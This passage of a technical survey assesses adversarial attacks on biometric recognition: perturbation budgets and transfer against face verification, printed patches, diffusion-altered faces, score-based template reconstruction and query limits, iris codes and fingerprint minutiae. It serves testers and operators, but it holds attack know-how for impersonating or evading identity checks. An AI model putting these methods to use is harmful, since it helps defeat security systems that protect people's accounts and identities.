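| Error rate under noise | Distance to a flat boundary | The same distance spread evenly, in grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 0.62 |
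| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 0.79 |

A typical noisy copy lies σ × √37,632 = 19.4 from the original. If noise reverses the decision for one copy in a million, the boundary is 40 times closer to the original than the noisy copies are. A well-chosen change of less than one grey level per value therefore reverses the decision every time, even though plainly visible noise almost never does. Reducing the error rate from one in 100 to one in a million only doubles the distance to the boundary.

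Obtaining such evidence also requires testing many noisy copies. By the rule of 3, a tester needs about 3 million copies without an error to show that the error rate is at most one in a million. Even then, a flat decision boundary could be only 0.48 away from the original input.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with PGD searches on networks that classify photographs of everyday objects and animals. For most test images, the nearest error was at roughly the distance the formula predicted, but the match for a single image can be poor. On a photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced one particular wrong label in 0.1% of copies, which implies a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found it at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance calculated from the noise.

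The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality supports part of the argument for a boundary of any shape, not just a flat one. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The clean photograph could lie farther from any error, because the inequality covers only the noisy copies. In one network trained on attack images, errors did lie farther away than the formula predicts.

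Ford and colleagues did not test face networks, whose boundaries may be less regular. Random noise would rarely land in the thin pockets of rejected images that the half-pixel experiment pointed to, so it would understate the danger even more than it does with a flat boundary. A noise test is still worth running because a system that fails it is not robust, but a system that passes still hasn't been tested against a directed search.

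### White-box results on face verification

Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, ran FGSM and PGD against a face verification system built from public components. The network takes 160 by 160 pixel crops. The system's decision threshold was 0.227, which gave an equal error rate of about 8%. The attacks altered only the first image in each of 200 mated and 200 non-mated pairs, all of which the system had classified correctly before the attack. The table shows the attack success rates, with the L∞ budgets converted to grey levels.

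| Budget, grey levels | FGSM, evasion | FGSM, impersonation | PGD, evasion | PGD, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 29.0% | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.8 | 22.5% | 43.5% | 27.5% | 55.5% |
| 1.0 | 31.5% | 62.5% | 39.0% | 72.0% |
| 1.3 | 39.5% | 72.0% | 49.5% | 82.5% |

At the largest budget, 1.3 grey levels, PGD left 34% of the decisions unchanged. The system gets 8% of pairs wrong without any attack, so its robust accuracy at this budget is at most about 31%. The true figure is probably lower, because Mahmoudifar used only seven steps, each one seventh of the budget, so a value reaches the edge of the budget only if its slope keeps the same sign throughout.

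Impersonation succeeded far more often than evasion here, although evasion should be easier in principle. The main reason is that the threshold was low, which left the non-mated pairs with a smaller margin. Mated pairs scored 0.607 on average, 0.380 above the threshold, while non-mated pairs scored −0.009, 0.236 below it. PGD reversed half of the mated pairs at about 1.3 grey levels and, by interpolation, half of the non-mated pairs at about 0.7. Dividing each margin by its budget shows that the score moved at a similar rate in both directions, roughly 0.30 per grey level for evasion and 0.34 for impersonation.

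If those rates also held at other thresholds, evasion would require a change of about 1.0 grey level at t = 0.30 and 0.5 at t = 0.45, while impersonation would require about 0.9 and 1.4. Doubling the threshold would double the change that an impersonator needs, but the change would still be much too faint to notice. Raising the threshold therefore cannot solve the problem of white-box attacks, and it would make evasion easier.

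The results do not carry over directly to a good commercial system. An FMR of 8% is hundreds of times higher than the limits discussed earlier, and tightening it to 1% would have made this system reject 18% of mated pairs. The attack also altered the aligned crop just before it entered the network, which gives the attacker control over the exact input values. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so it could not store the three smallest changes in the table.

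*Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, by Li, Khalil and colleagues, reports much lower success rates on an older network, VGG-Face. It measures the root mean square change, which is the L2 size divided by the square root of the number of values. Attackers impersonated a given celebrity in 10.4% of combinations at 1.5 grey levels and in 39.9% at 2. Li and colleagues found the noise easy to see above 2 grey levels. Mahmoudifar had a success rate of 82.5% with a smaller change, since no value changed by more than 1.3 grey levels and the root mean square therefore could not exceed 1.3.

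Much of the difference probably comes from the type of decision being attacked. VGG-Face chose the best match among 2,622 celebrities, so the altered picture had to resemble the victim more than it resembled any of the others, including the attacker. In verification at a threshold of 0.227, the picture only had to resemble the victim a little. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the decision rule, the threshold and the FMR at that threshold.

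Success rates also varied widely around the average from person to person. At 2 grey levels, one attacker could impersonate 58% of the other celebrities, another 17.7% and a third 6.5%. Impersonation was easier within a demographic group, where ordinary false matches are also more common. Among young white men, attackers succeeded in 25.7% of combinations at 1.5 grey levels, compared with 10.4% overall. A test with only a few attackers, or with pairs drawn at random, can therefore miss the most exposed users.

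Li and colleagues also required a single change to work on several photographs of the attacker. At 2 grey levels, the success rate fell from 39.9% for one photograph to 2.3% for two and 0.6% for three. This difficulty affects an attacker who has to wear the change in front of a camera, because the pose and light will differ each time. An attacker who uploads a finished file can avoid it by computing a new change for each picture.

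### Comparing attacks, bounds and a fixed test suite

PGD and estimating a Lipschitz constant both take a long time and require access to the network's internals. Zhang and Sun built RobFace, a fixed set of altered face pairs, to avoid both problems. The tester runs the system on the set once and counts how often it still decides correctly. This works only if changes computed on one network also affect others, which must be tested separately.

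To build the set, Zhang and Sun used a single network to alter 6,000 pairs of faces gradually, and kept versions with both weak and strong effects. For glasses covering up to 5% of the picture, this gave about 600,000 candidates. They then measured the robustness of five face systems with PGD and searched for a subset of candidates on which the systems' scores were proportional to their PGD results. The final set for glasses has 2,334 pairs. Similar sets exist for L2 and L∞ changes, masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose.

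Zhang and Sun compared three methods on nine face systems, including PGD and CLEVER. CLEVER estimates the Lipschitz constant near an image from sampled gradients. Its result is an estimate and not a proven bound, since the steepest point may lie between the samples. The table gives the time for one system and one kind of change, averaged over the nine systems from the times they list.

| Method | Average time | Needs internals | Kinds of change covered |
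|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.6 hours | yes | all eight |
| CLEVER | 2.5 hours | yes | L2 and L∞ only |
| RobFace | 40 seconds | no | all eight |

Building the set took nearly ten hours for each kind of change, but it only has to be done once. Across the nine systems, the correlation between RobFace and PGD was 0.90 for glasses, 0.92 for L∞ changes, 0.97 for L2 changes and lens distortion, and 0.99 for the other four kinds of change. CLEVER agreed less well. Zhang and Sun report correlations of 0.48 and 0.63 but do not make clear whether these are with PGD or with RobFace.

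These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they include the five systems used to choose the pairs. On the three systems that Zhang and Sun held back for testing, the average correlation was 0.95. With only three points, a correlation that high would arise by chance about one time in ten for any single kind of change. When they left out a safeguard against overfitting, the set for glasses matched the five tuning systems perfectly but ranked the held-back systems almost in reverse, with a correlation of −0.83.

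A high correlation means that RobFace ranks systems in nearly the right order, but its percentages may still be inaccurate. For lighting, the correlation was 0.99 although the scores differed visibly from those of PGD. A buyer can use the set to compare products or successive versions of one product, but a score of 90% does not mean that 90% of users are safe from every attack. The order also depends on the kind of change. One system was among the most robust to changes of pose and the least robust to glasses.

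Another weakness of a fixed set is that a supplier can train on it. When Zhang and Sun retrained one system on the published pairs, its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. When they drew a new set from the candidates using a different random seed, the score fell to 0.52. They regard the remaining gain as a real improvement, since training on altered images is a defence. But the same method generated the candidates for both sets, so the system may only have learned patterns specific to that method. A buyer using such a test should keep the seed secret and ask for a PGD test of the same version before accepting a large improvement as genuine.

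## Testing perturbed face images under realistic conditions

The white-box results above assume that the attacker knows the network completely and controls its exact input values. Most people who attack an installed system have to compute the perturbation on a different network. The perturbed image must then pass through a face detector, a resizing step and perhaps a camera, any of which can weaken the perturbation, so a realistic test includes these steps.

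### The test plan

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes each test by four properties: the kind of perturbation, what the attacker knows, the attacker's goal, and whether one perturbation must work on a single picture or on many. To judge an installed system, a tester must also specify what the system returns, how many queries the attacker may make, and the decision threshold.

| Condition | Options |
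|---|---|
| Goal | Impersonation or evasion |
| Knowledge | Network design, training data, preprocessing |
| Access | A decision only, or a score |
| Query budget | Number of samples the attacker may submit to the target |
| Delivery | An altered file, or an object or light in front of the camera |
| Reuse | One perturbation per picture, or one for many people |
| Threshold | The installed value, with its measured FMR and FNMR |

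How much the attacker knows about the network can change the result completely. Tong and colleagues attacked five networks, each trained to recognize the same number of people (100), and counted how often the networks misidentified an altered picture. The noise in the table changed each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels. The "frames" were strong patterns inserted where a pair of glasses would sit. Attackers who did not know the network's design used the other four networks as substitutes.

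| Attacker knows | Noise, FaceNet | Frames, FaceNet | Noise, ArcFace | Frames, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 13% | 81% | 3% |
| Training data | 83% | 16% | 78% | 3% |
| Network design | 100% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

Knowing the network's design helped attackers far more than knowing its training data. A supplier therefore helps attackers more by naming the public network inside a product than by naming the data set. Each figure comes from only 100 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little.

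Attackers with no knowledge did better with the frames in verification at an FMR of one in 1,000, succeeding in 54% of cases on FaceNet and 79% on VGGFace, an older network. Tong and colleagues conclude that verification is the more vulnerable task. Their figures support this for frames but not for noise, whose success rate on FaceNet fell from 83% to 55% in verification.

An attack's success also depends on whether the same pattern must work on several people. When the attacker had full knowledge of the ArcFace network, eyeglass frames made for one picture evaded it 98% of the time, but a single frame pattern that had to work on 20 people succeeded only 2% of the time. A coarse coloured pattern on a face mask still succeeded 67% of the time when it had to work on 20 people.

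### Why perturbations transfer

A perturbation can transfer between networks because networks trained to tell people apart rely on similar features of the face. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) builds on the related observation that if one good network gives two faces similar templates, another good network usually does too. The two sets of templates therefore have nearly the same geometry, so the slopes of the two networks' scores should agree at least in part.

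The earlier illustrative network shows what partial agreement is worth. Moving all 37,632 values by 8 grey levels in the best directions changed its score by 0.35. Suppose the attacker takes the directions from a substitute network, and they are right for a share q of the values. If all slopes have the same size, the wrong directions cancel an equal number of right ones, which leaves a movement of

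(2q − 1) × 0.35.

When the substitute is right for q = 55% of the values, the score moves by 0.035, which is a tenth of the white-box effect but 19 times the effect of random noise. To cover a margin of 0.25, the substitute would have to be right for about 85% of the values. An attacker with a poorer substitute needs a larger perturbation or a pair closer to the threshold.

Attackers can make a perturbation more likely to transfer to another network by computing it on several networks at once, because a perturbation that works on all of them is more likely to work on one more. Tong and colleagues did this whenever the target's design was unknown. Refining a perturbation for many steps on one network can make it transfer less well, since it starts to fit that network's peculiarities. A tester who tries only one substitute network and sees little transfer has therefore tested only a weak attack.

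### Changing the face detector

In their detector experiment, Croft and colleagues gave the attacker the target's recognition network. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with three evasion methods and tried seven face detectors for both the attacker and the target. The table shows the share of photographs altered with one of these methods, LowKey, that evaded recognition for some of the detectors.

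| Detector used for the attack | Target uses MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 99% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 95% | 100% |
| Centerface | 58% | 22% | 80% | 53% |
| MTCNN, with varied preprocessing | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The 22% figure corresponds to the 78% reduction mentioned earlier. MTCNN and RetinaFace crop faces similarly, so perturbations transfer between them with almost no loss. However, overlap between the crops explains only part of the pattern. In Croft and colleagues' comparison for Centerface, it accounted for 15% of the variation in the loss.

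Some of the remaining difference between detectors probably comes from the thresholds. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, at a false match rate of 5%. For the MTCNN perturbations, the average similarity score between the altered and original pictures was 0.39 with OpenCV and 0.56 with Dlib. The perturbations had therefore lost more of their effect with Dlib, yet far more pictures evaded recognition, presumably because its threshold was higher. Swapping the detector changes both the scores and the threshold, so a tester should report the scores as well as the success rate.

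For the last row of the table, the attacker computed each perturbation over several crops and resizing methods. This recovered much of the lost attack success, but the crops came from the same seven detectors used in the test. A detector outside that set might still reduce the attack's success more.

Even when the attacker knows which face detector is used, the attack becomes less effective. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on the altered pictures, the noise had shifted the detected face slightly, and the average LowKey score rose from −0.58 to −0.30. The choice of resizing method made little difference.

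Croft and colleagues left out alignment, which Parlayıcı and colleagues say would remove much of the variation between detectors. Parlayıcı and colleagues included detection, alignment and cropping in their own test, which applied perturbations made on three networks to a fourth. These steps cut the evasion rate of a standard noise method from 54.8% with whole photographs to 24.3%. The rate for their own method, which uses coarser patterns, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. A large drop after a change in preprocessing may therefore be due only to the tester's choice of a fragile attack.

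The drop in success rate also depends on the perturbation budget. With the standard method, realistic preprocessing lowered the success rate by 2.7 percentage points at 8 grey levels, 22.2 at 16 and 5.2 at 32. The average score shifted by nearly the same amount at all three budgets, between 0.028 and 0.037. Almost no attacks succeeded at the smallest budget and nearly all succeeded at the largest, so the shift moved few images across the threshold in either case.

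### Perturbations in front of a camera

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and colleagues showed that wearing printed eyeglass frames could mislead a face recognition network. Tong and colleagues tested frames that existed only in image files. Digital frames are quicker to test, and printing, light and movement do not weaken their effect. If they fail, printed frames will probably fail too, but their success does not show that printed frames would work.

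Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, tested a printed forehead patch on ten people. They computed its grey pattern from the scores an ArcFace network returned for roughly 10,000 queries. The participants then walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, indoors and outdoors, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. For each video frame, the software searched for the best match among pictures of strangers and ten reference pictures of each participant. ArcFace misidentified 63.4% to 71.6% of frames, depending on the light and the database. FaceNet, which they had not used to make the patch, misidentified 92.0% to 99.4%.

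The digital tests by Kaznacheev and colleagues suggest why an attack can, oddly, work better on an unseen network than on the one it was made for.

| Covering on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Computed patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |

Replacing the forehead with another person's, without any computed pattern, defeated FaceNet in two thirds of cases, so most of the apparent transfer reflects FaceNet's sensitivity to a changed forehead. On ArcFace, the computed pattern accounts for nearly all of the effect. Any test of a worn perturbation needs such controls, as well as a recording of the same people without the perturbation. The table of physical results does not include such a recording.

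A rate per frame also overstates the wearer's chance of escaping a video system, which needs to recognise the wearer in only one frame. If frames were independent, the chance of failing on ten in a row would be about 1% for ArcFace, which failed on 63.4% of frames, and 43% for FaceNet, which failed on 92.0%. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true chances are higher. The test included only ten people, so its thousands of frames provide little information about how results vary between people.

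In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the lighting rather than the face, photographing printed portraits of enrolled people under coloured light. A recognition network will usually match such a print because it shows the right face, so the light only has to mislead the presentation attack detection (PAD). A research PAD network accepted 7% of the prints in ordinary light and 96% under the most effective coloured lighting. Under that lighting, 88% also passed a quality check and the face comparison.

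Two commercial PAD products accepted only 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 such photographs. The colours in this test were random, so an attacker who tuned them to a product might do better. Cao and colleagues add that commercial systems impose further conditions, such as requiring the area around the face to be visible, which can reveal the edge of a print.

In a survey of 40 people who work in industry, 78% thought visible changes, such as patches and coloured light, were more harmful than faint noise, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. Everyone agreed that cheap equipment makes an attack more threatening. Half said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks.

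The survey usefully challenges research that treats invisibility as the main goal, because there may be nobody at the door to notice an attack. It is weaker evidence about which attacks are common, because the respondents were online crowdworkers who had just read descriptions of the attacks with their success rates, and they rated the researchers' own attack as the most threatening.

### Faces altered with diffusion models

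A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Several recent attacks steer this process so that known face recognition networks match the resulting picture to the victim, while it still looks like an ordinary photograph of the attacker.

In *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) altered 1,000 pictures from each of two data sets to impersonate five people. They used three networks to guide each image and a fourth to test it. On average 85.9% succeeded, ranging from 63.4% on FaceNet to 96.2% on MobileFace. The older noise methods in their comparison averaged 41% to 70%. In *Flux-Guard*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report average success rates of 86.5% and 75.6% on two data sets for pictures that the user also edits, for instance by changing the hair colour.

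These changes are large by the measures used earlier. *Adv-TGD* reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.18 decibels between the original and changed images, which corresponds to a root mean square change of about 10 grey levels. In Mahmoudifar's white-box test, a change of 1.3 grey levels was enough. The larger change may look more natural because it follows the shape of the face, but a tester who limits attackers to 8 grey levels would miss it.

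*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) tested a second method by the same researchers on the same networks and reported an average success rate of 84.86%. This result should not count as independent confirmation. Each of its eight success rates is 98.8% of the corresponding figure in *Adv-TGD*. Several, such as 87.72%, are also impossible for a single run on 1,000 pictures, which can only produce multiples of 0.1%.

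Both research groups also tested commercial services, but they reported the services' confidence scores rather than the share of pictures that would have been accepted at a customer's threshold.

### The thresholds behind published success rates

Many published tests use thresholds far looser than the FMR of one in 10,000 that NIST requires for government logins.

| Work | Goal | FMR at the threshold | Compared with NIST's limit |
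|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | Evasion | 5 in 100 | 500 times looser |
| Ahmadieh and Karimian, both papers | Impersonation | 1 in 100 | 100 times looser |
| Wang and colleagues | Impersonation | 1 in 100 | 100 times looser |
| Tong and colleagues, verification | Evasion | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times looser |

In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on each standard test set, rather than setting it from a false match rate.

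A loose threshold makes impersonation look easier and evasion look harder. The diffusion results therefore overstate the danger to a well-configured login, and Croft and colleagues would have measured higher evasion rates with a stricter threshold.

The actual thresholds may be even looser. At a false match rate of one in 100, about 1% of unaltered pictures should be accepted as the victim. In both papers by Ahmadieh and Karimian, the row for unaltered pictures shows an average of 4.31% and a maximum of 13.6%. In the table by Wang and colleagues, the average for one data set is 10.4%, and MobileFace accepts 23.1%.

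One possible reason is that the tests had only four or five victims, so a single victim whose template matches many strangers can raise the average considerably. Another possible reason is the preprocessing. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 published methods and found that ten used the same four thresholds, but none of the papers explains where they came from. These thresholds accept 2.3% to 5.4% of strangers when the networks receive whole photographs instead of aligned crops. Correcting the thresholds more than halved two published impersonation results.

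Converting an attack's success rate at a false match rate of one in 100 to its success rate at one in 10,000 requires knowing how the attack scores are spread. Suppose attack and non-mated scores are both normally distributed, non-mated scores have a mean of 0, and the threshold for one in 100 is 0.179. The threshold for one in 10,000 is then 0.286. If 85.9% of attack scores exceed the first threshold, half exceed the second when their standard deviation is 0.10, but only 14% do when it is 0.05. Publishing the full distribution of attack scores would let readers calculate the success rate at their own threshold.

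Few published results cover perturbed faces in ordinary verification at a false match rate of one in 10,000 or stricter. The nearest comparison is *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026), which examines software that removes a person's identity from a picture. The attacker perturbs the picture beforehand so that the software fails to remove the identity. The table shows how often an ArcFace network still recognised the person after the developers had retrained the software on such attacks.

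| FMR | Perturbation made on ArcFace | On ElasticFace | On AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21.9% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.4% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.7% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Making the FMR a hundred times stricter reduced success to between a seventh and a ninth for the two transferred attacks, but only to two fifths for the attack made on the same kind of network. Whether login systems behave similarly remains to be tested, but if they do, a strict threshold will help much more against attackers who have to guess the network.

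### What returned scores add

Suppose an impersonator's picture scores 0.10 against a threshold of 0.40, and a small change raises the score to 0.11. An attacker who can see the scores learns that the change helped. Repeatedly keeping the changes that raise the score is called hill climbing. A system that returns only decisions would reject both pictures, so the attacker would learn almost nothing.

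Scores also allow a more direct approach. Because a score is a sum of products, it gives the attacker one linear equation in the 512 unknown numbers of the victim's template. Suppose the attacker knows the templates of k submitted pictures and these point in independent random directions. The best estimate of the victim's template will then typically have a cosine similarity to it of

√(k/512).

This is 0.14 after 10 scores and 0.44 after 100, which would exceed a threshold of 0.40. The calculation assumes that the attacker can turn the estimate back into a picture without loss. On the other hand, faces are not spread evenly over the sphere, so well-chosen pictures reveal more than random ones.

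Kim and colleagues report in *Breaking High Confidence* that earlier score-based attacks needed between 4,000 and 300,000 queries, while theirs needs at most 100. Their attack reconstructs a face that matches the enrolled template instead of perturbing an existing photograph, so the change is not small. Open-source systems accepted 32.6% to 89.3% of the reconstructions at a false match rate of one in a million. Amazon's service accepted 92.8% at a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. An earlier method with the same number of queries had a success rate of 13.9% at a threshold of 90.

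A very strict threshold does not protect against an attacker who can read precise scores for comparisons with the victim's template. This attack would not work against a login that shows only "accepted" or "rejected". Operators should check whether scores leak in other ways, such as through error messages, logs or developer interfaces.

Limiting query speed is less effective than capping the total number of scores returned for any one enrolled person. Kaznacheev and colleagues list typical limits for Microsoft's face service of 20 queries a minute on a free account and 10 a second on a paid one. At those speeds, 10,000 queries take about eight hours on the free account and 17 minutes on the paid one. The 100-query result suggests that a cap on total scores has to be low.

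### Perturbing one's own photographs

Some people use the same techniques to keep face search engines from identifying them. Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) make faint changes to photographs before the owner posts them. Flux-Guard combines this protection with image editing.

The usual success measure can exaggerate how much privacy face-perturbation tools provide. Wang and colleagues count a picture as protected if it matches a chosen other person, but the owner wants it not to match them. A picture can match both people because the regions a system accepts as matches for different people overlap. In a search of 504 people, the chosen person came first for 58.5% of Flux-Guard pictures on average, and for 26.3% with FaceNet. Somebody else, possibly the owner, came first in the remaining searches. LowKey's developers tested privacy more directly by checking whether searches matched pictures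 to other photographs of their owner. Parlayıcı and colleagues note that later research largely abandoned this test, along with LowKey's practice of computing the changes through face detection and alignment.

A more basic objection is that later networks may undo the protection. The owner cannot change a photograph that somebody has already copied, but a search company can process it again with every new network. For example, if each new network had an independent 10% chance of recognising a protected picture, about 41% of such pictures would be recognised by at least one of five new networks.

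Parlayıcı and colleagues provide some evidence for this concern. They tested protected pictures on three newer networks that had not been used to make them. Moving from whole photographs to aligned crops removed 90% to 98% of the protection that the standard noise method had appeared to give, and 20% to 69% of the protection from their coarser patterns. Accounting for alignment when computing the changes restored 24 to 58 percentage points of protection on these networks and on a commercial system. Careful design can therefore protect pictures against some unfamiliar networks, although nobody can yet test whether that protection will hold against future ones.

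Search companies can also process the pictures to remove the perturbation. Wang and colleagues report that Flux-Guard kept a high success rate after compression, two kinds of blurring and cleaning with a diffusion model. These are general-purpose filters, but a company that collected enough protected pictures could train its network on them. It may not need to do this, since friends, employers and news sites post unprotected photographs of the same people.

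## Perturbed fingerprints, irises and voices

In the face experiments, the score is the cosine between two vectors, and a perturbation is small if it changes each pixel by a few grey levels. Systems for other traits often store a different kind of template, which affects both the decision boundary and which perturbations count as small.

| Trait | Template | Score | Measure of a small change |
|---|---|---|---|
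| Face | Vector | Cosine similarity | Grey levels per pixel |
| Iris | String of bits | Share of bits that differ | Grey levels, or number of bits |
| Fingerprint | List of ridge points, or a vector | Quality of the pairing between points, or cosine | Grey levels, or distance the points move |
| Voice | Vector | Cosine similarity | Power of the noise relative to the speech |

### The iris code

Daugman's *How Iris Recognition Works* describes the classic method. An infrared camera photographs the eye, and software unwraps the ring of the iris into a rectangular strip. The software then compares many overlapping patches of the strip with small wave patterns called Gabor wavelets. For each patch it keeps only the phase, an angle that depends on where the light and dark bands lie, and uses two bits to record which of four quadrants the angle falls in. Together these bits form an iris code of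 2,048 bits. A second string of bits, the mask, marks places spoiled by eyelids, lashes or reflections.

The score is the fractional Hamming distance:

HD = (unmasked bits that differ) / (bits unmasked in both codes).

A lower score means the codes are more similar, so the system accepts if HD ≤ t, and lowering t makes it stricter. *Quick Primer*, a short explanation of the method, compares the eight-bit codes 11000100 and 01101110, which differ in four places, so HD = 0.5. Because heads and cameras tilt, the software also tries shifted versions of one code. Shifting the second code one place to the left gives 11011100, which differs from the first in only two places, and the software keeps this lower score of 0.25.

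### Why chance matches are so rare

Bits from two different eyes agree or disagree like coin tosses, so the score should be close to 0.5. In Daugman's 9.1 million comparisons of different eyes, it averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation σ of 0.0317. For N independent tosses with probability p = 0.5, σ² = p(1 − p)/N, which gives

N = 0.25 / 0.0317² ≈ 249.

Neighbouring bits tend to change together, so the 2,048 bits vary only as much as 249 independent bits would. The binomial distribution for 249 coin tosses closely fitted the observed scores, including the tail. Trying seven rotations and keeping the best score lowers the mean to 0.458 and makes a false match up to seven times as likely.

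The table combines Daugman's false match rates with the number of bits an attacker would have to change. The bit counts are calculated from the average scores and assume that no bits are masked. Images of the same eye, mostly taken with different cameras, had an average distance of 0.110.

| Threshold | FMR | Bits to change, evasion | Bits to change, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 in 133,000 | 492 | 221 |
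| 0.32 | 1 in 26 million | 430 | 283 |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.5 billion | 389 | 324 |
| 0.26 | 1 in 10 trillion | 307 | 406 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.32 to 0.26 makes chance matches almost 400,000 times rarer, but an impersonator has to change only 43% more bits. Even changing the 283 bits needed at a threshold of 0.32 is easier than it seems, because they are 14% of the code, which corresponds to about 34 of the 249 independent bits.

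Large tests support the table. Daugman's *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* reports an FMR below one in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds, in comparisons of 632,500 images from border crossings in the United Arab Emirates. These comparisons reuse the same images many times, so they are far from independent, but *Quick Primer* reports that NIST confirmed the predicted rates in a trillion comparisons.

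The table applies only to similar codes and images. *Iris Recognition* (2020) found that the number of independent bits fell from at least 536 to 123 as image resolution decreased. With 123 independent bits and seven rotations, the binomial model gives an FMR of roughly one in 4,000 at a threshold of 0.32, instead of one in 26 million. Learned iris matchers may also behave differently. Daugman found that a person's left and right eyes, which are genetically identical, were no more alike than the eyes of strangers. NIST now notes a small correlation between a person's two eyes for iris codes, and a much stronger one for some newer neural matchers.

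### Current iris results

NIST's ongoing iris identification test, IREX 10, measures how many enrolled people a system misses at a fixed false positive identification rate (FPIR). In May 2026, NIST reported these results for one submission, with 500,000 people enrolled.

| Images used | Missed at an FPIR of 1 in 100 | Missed at an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes | 0.51% | 0.61% |
| One eye | 1.2% | 11.3% |

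A false positive identification rate (FPIR) of one in 100 against 500,000 people requires a false match rate (FMR) of about one in 50 million per person. The 11.3% looks inconsistent with the other figures. It may be a misprint for 1.3%, or a few comparisons between different people's eyes may have scored so high that the threshold had to be much stricter.

The best matcher in NIST's 2018 test had a miss rate of 0.67% at a false positive identification rate of one in 1,000, with 160,000 people enrolled. The 2026 submission did slightly better on an enrollment list three times as long, although the images differed. That submission was not the leader in 2026; Neurotechnology ranked first in every accuracy category, according to Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology takes top spot in NIST iris recognition evaluation*.

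In an earlier analysis, NIST found that almost all of the best matchers' failures happened because the person was blinking, moving or looking away. In the current test, discarding the 1% of searches with the worst image quality removes almost 20% of the misses. Someone may therefore be able to avoid a match just by squinting, unless the operator insists on a good image.

### Computed perturbations of iris images

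A bit in an iris code flips when its wavelet response changes sign. The closer the response is to zero, the smaller the change in brightness needed to flip the bit. Gradient methods cannot use the bits directly because each bit stays constant until it jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*, avoided this problem by training a neural network to imitate OSIRIS, an open-source iris system. The network's codes differed from those of OSIRIS by less than 2%. They then used the network to compute perturbations for 3,040 images of 231 people, with a threshold of 0.32, for which they gave an FMR of about one in a million. The table shows their results for steps of about an eighth of a grey level. The limit in the first column is the step size times the number of steps, and many pixels will have changed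 by less than this.

| Limit per pixel, grey levels | Steps | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| 13 | 100 | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| 26 | 200 | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| 38 | 300 | 99.6% | 97.6% |

In Mahmoudifar's white-box test on faces, half of the evasion attempts succeeded at 1.3 grey levels, about a tenth of what this iris attack needed. A stricter threshold makes evasion easier, so the iris system's stricter threshold does not explain the gap. Iris codes may be harder to perturb, or the iris attack may have been less efficient.

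Soleymani and colleagues appear to have scored the attacks using codes from the imitation network, so the success rates do not measure how often OSIRIS itself would have made the wrong decision. The network's error was below 2% on ordinary images, but it could be larger on images designed to exploit the network. A tester can easily settle this by running the altered strips through the original encoder. Soleymani and colleagues also altered the unwrapped strip, which an attacker could do only by interfering with the software after it had found the iris.

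They also tried comparing only 1,024 randomly chosen bits. With steps of a quarter of a grey level, an evader who knew which bits were compared needed less than half the average change required for the full code, while one who did not know needed more than twice as much.

### How fingerprint matchers use ridge points

Most fingerprint matchers compare the positions and directions of minutiae (ridge endings and forks). They search for the shift and rotation that align the most minutiae within some tolerance, then calculate a score from the matched pairs. A learned matcher such as DeepPrint instead turns the whole print into a fixed-length vector, as a face network does.

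A small change to the image can add or remove a minutia. If a few pixels darken between the end of a ridge and its neighbour, the ending becomes a fork, and a small gap in a ridge creates two new endings. The software that finds the minutiae also applies a sharp cutoff. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) used an extractor that rates how much each place in the print resembles a minutia and keeps the places rated above 0.2. A change that lowered a rating from 0.21 to 0.19 would therefore delete the minutia.

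Losing one minutia seldom matters, because extractors already make many mistakes. In *White-Box Evaluation of Fingerprint Matchers*, Grosz, Paulter and colleagues (2019) took typical error rates from a study of real prints. On average, extractors misplaced a minutia by 4 pixels, missed 21% of the true minutiae, and added false ones equal to 52% of the true total. They then applied random errors to minutiae from synthetic prints and tested two commercial matchers and the open-source SourceAFIS at a false accept rate of one in 10,000.

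| Random change to the minutiae | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Moving them | 15 to 20 pixels |
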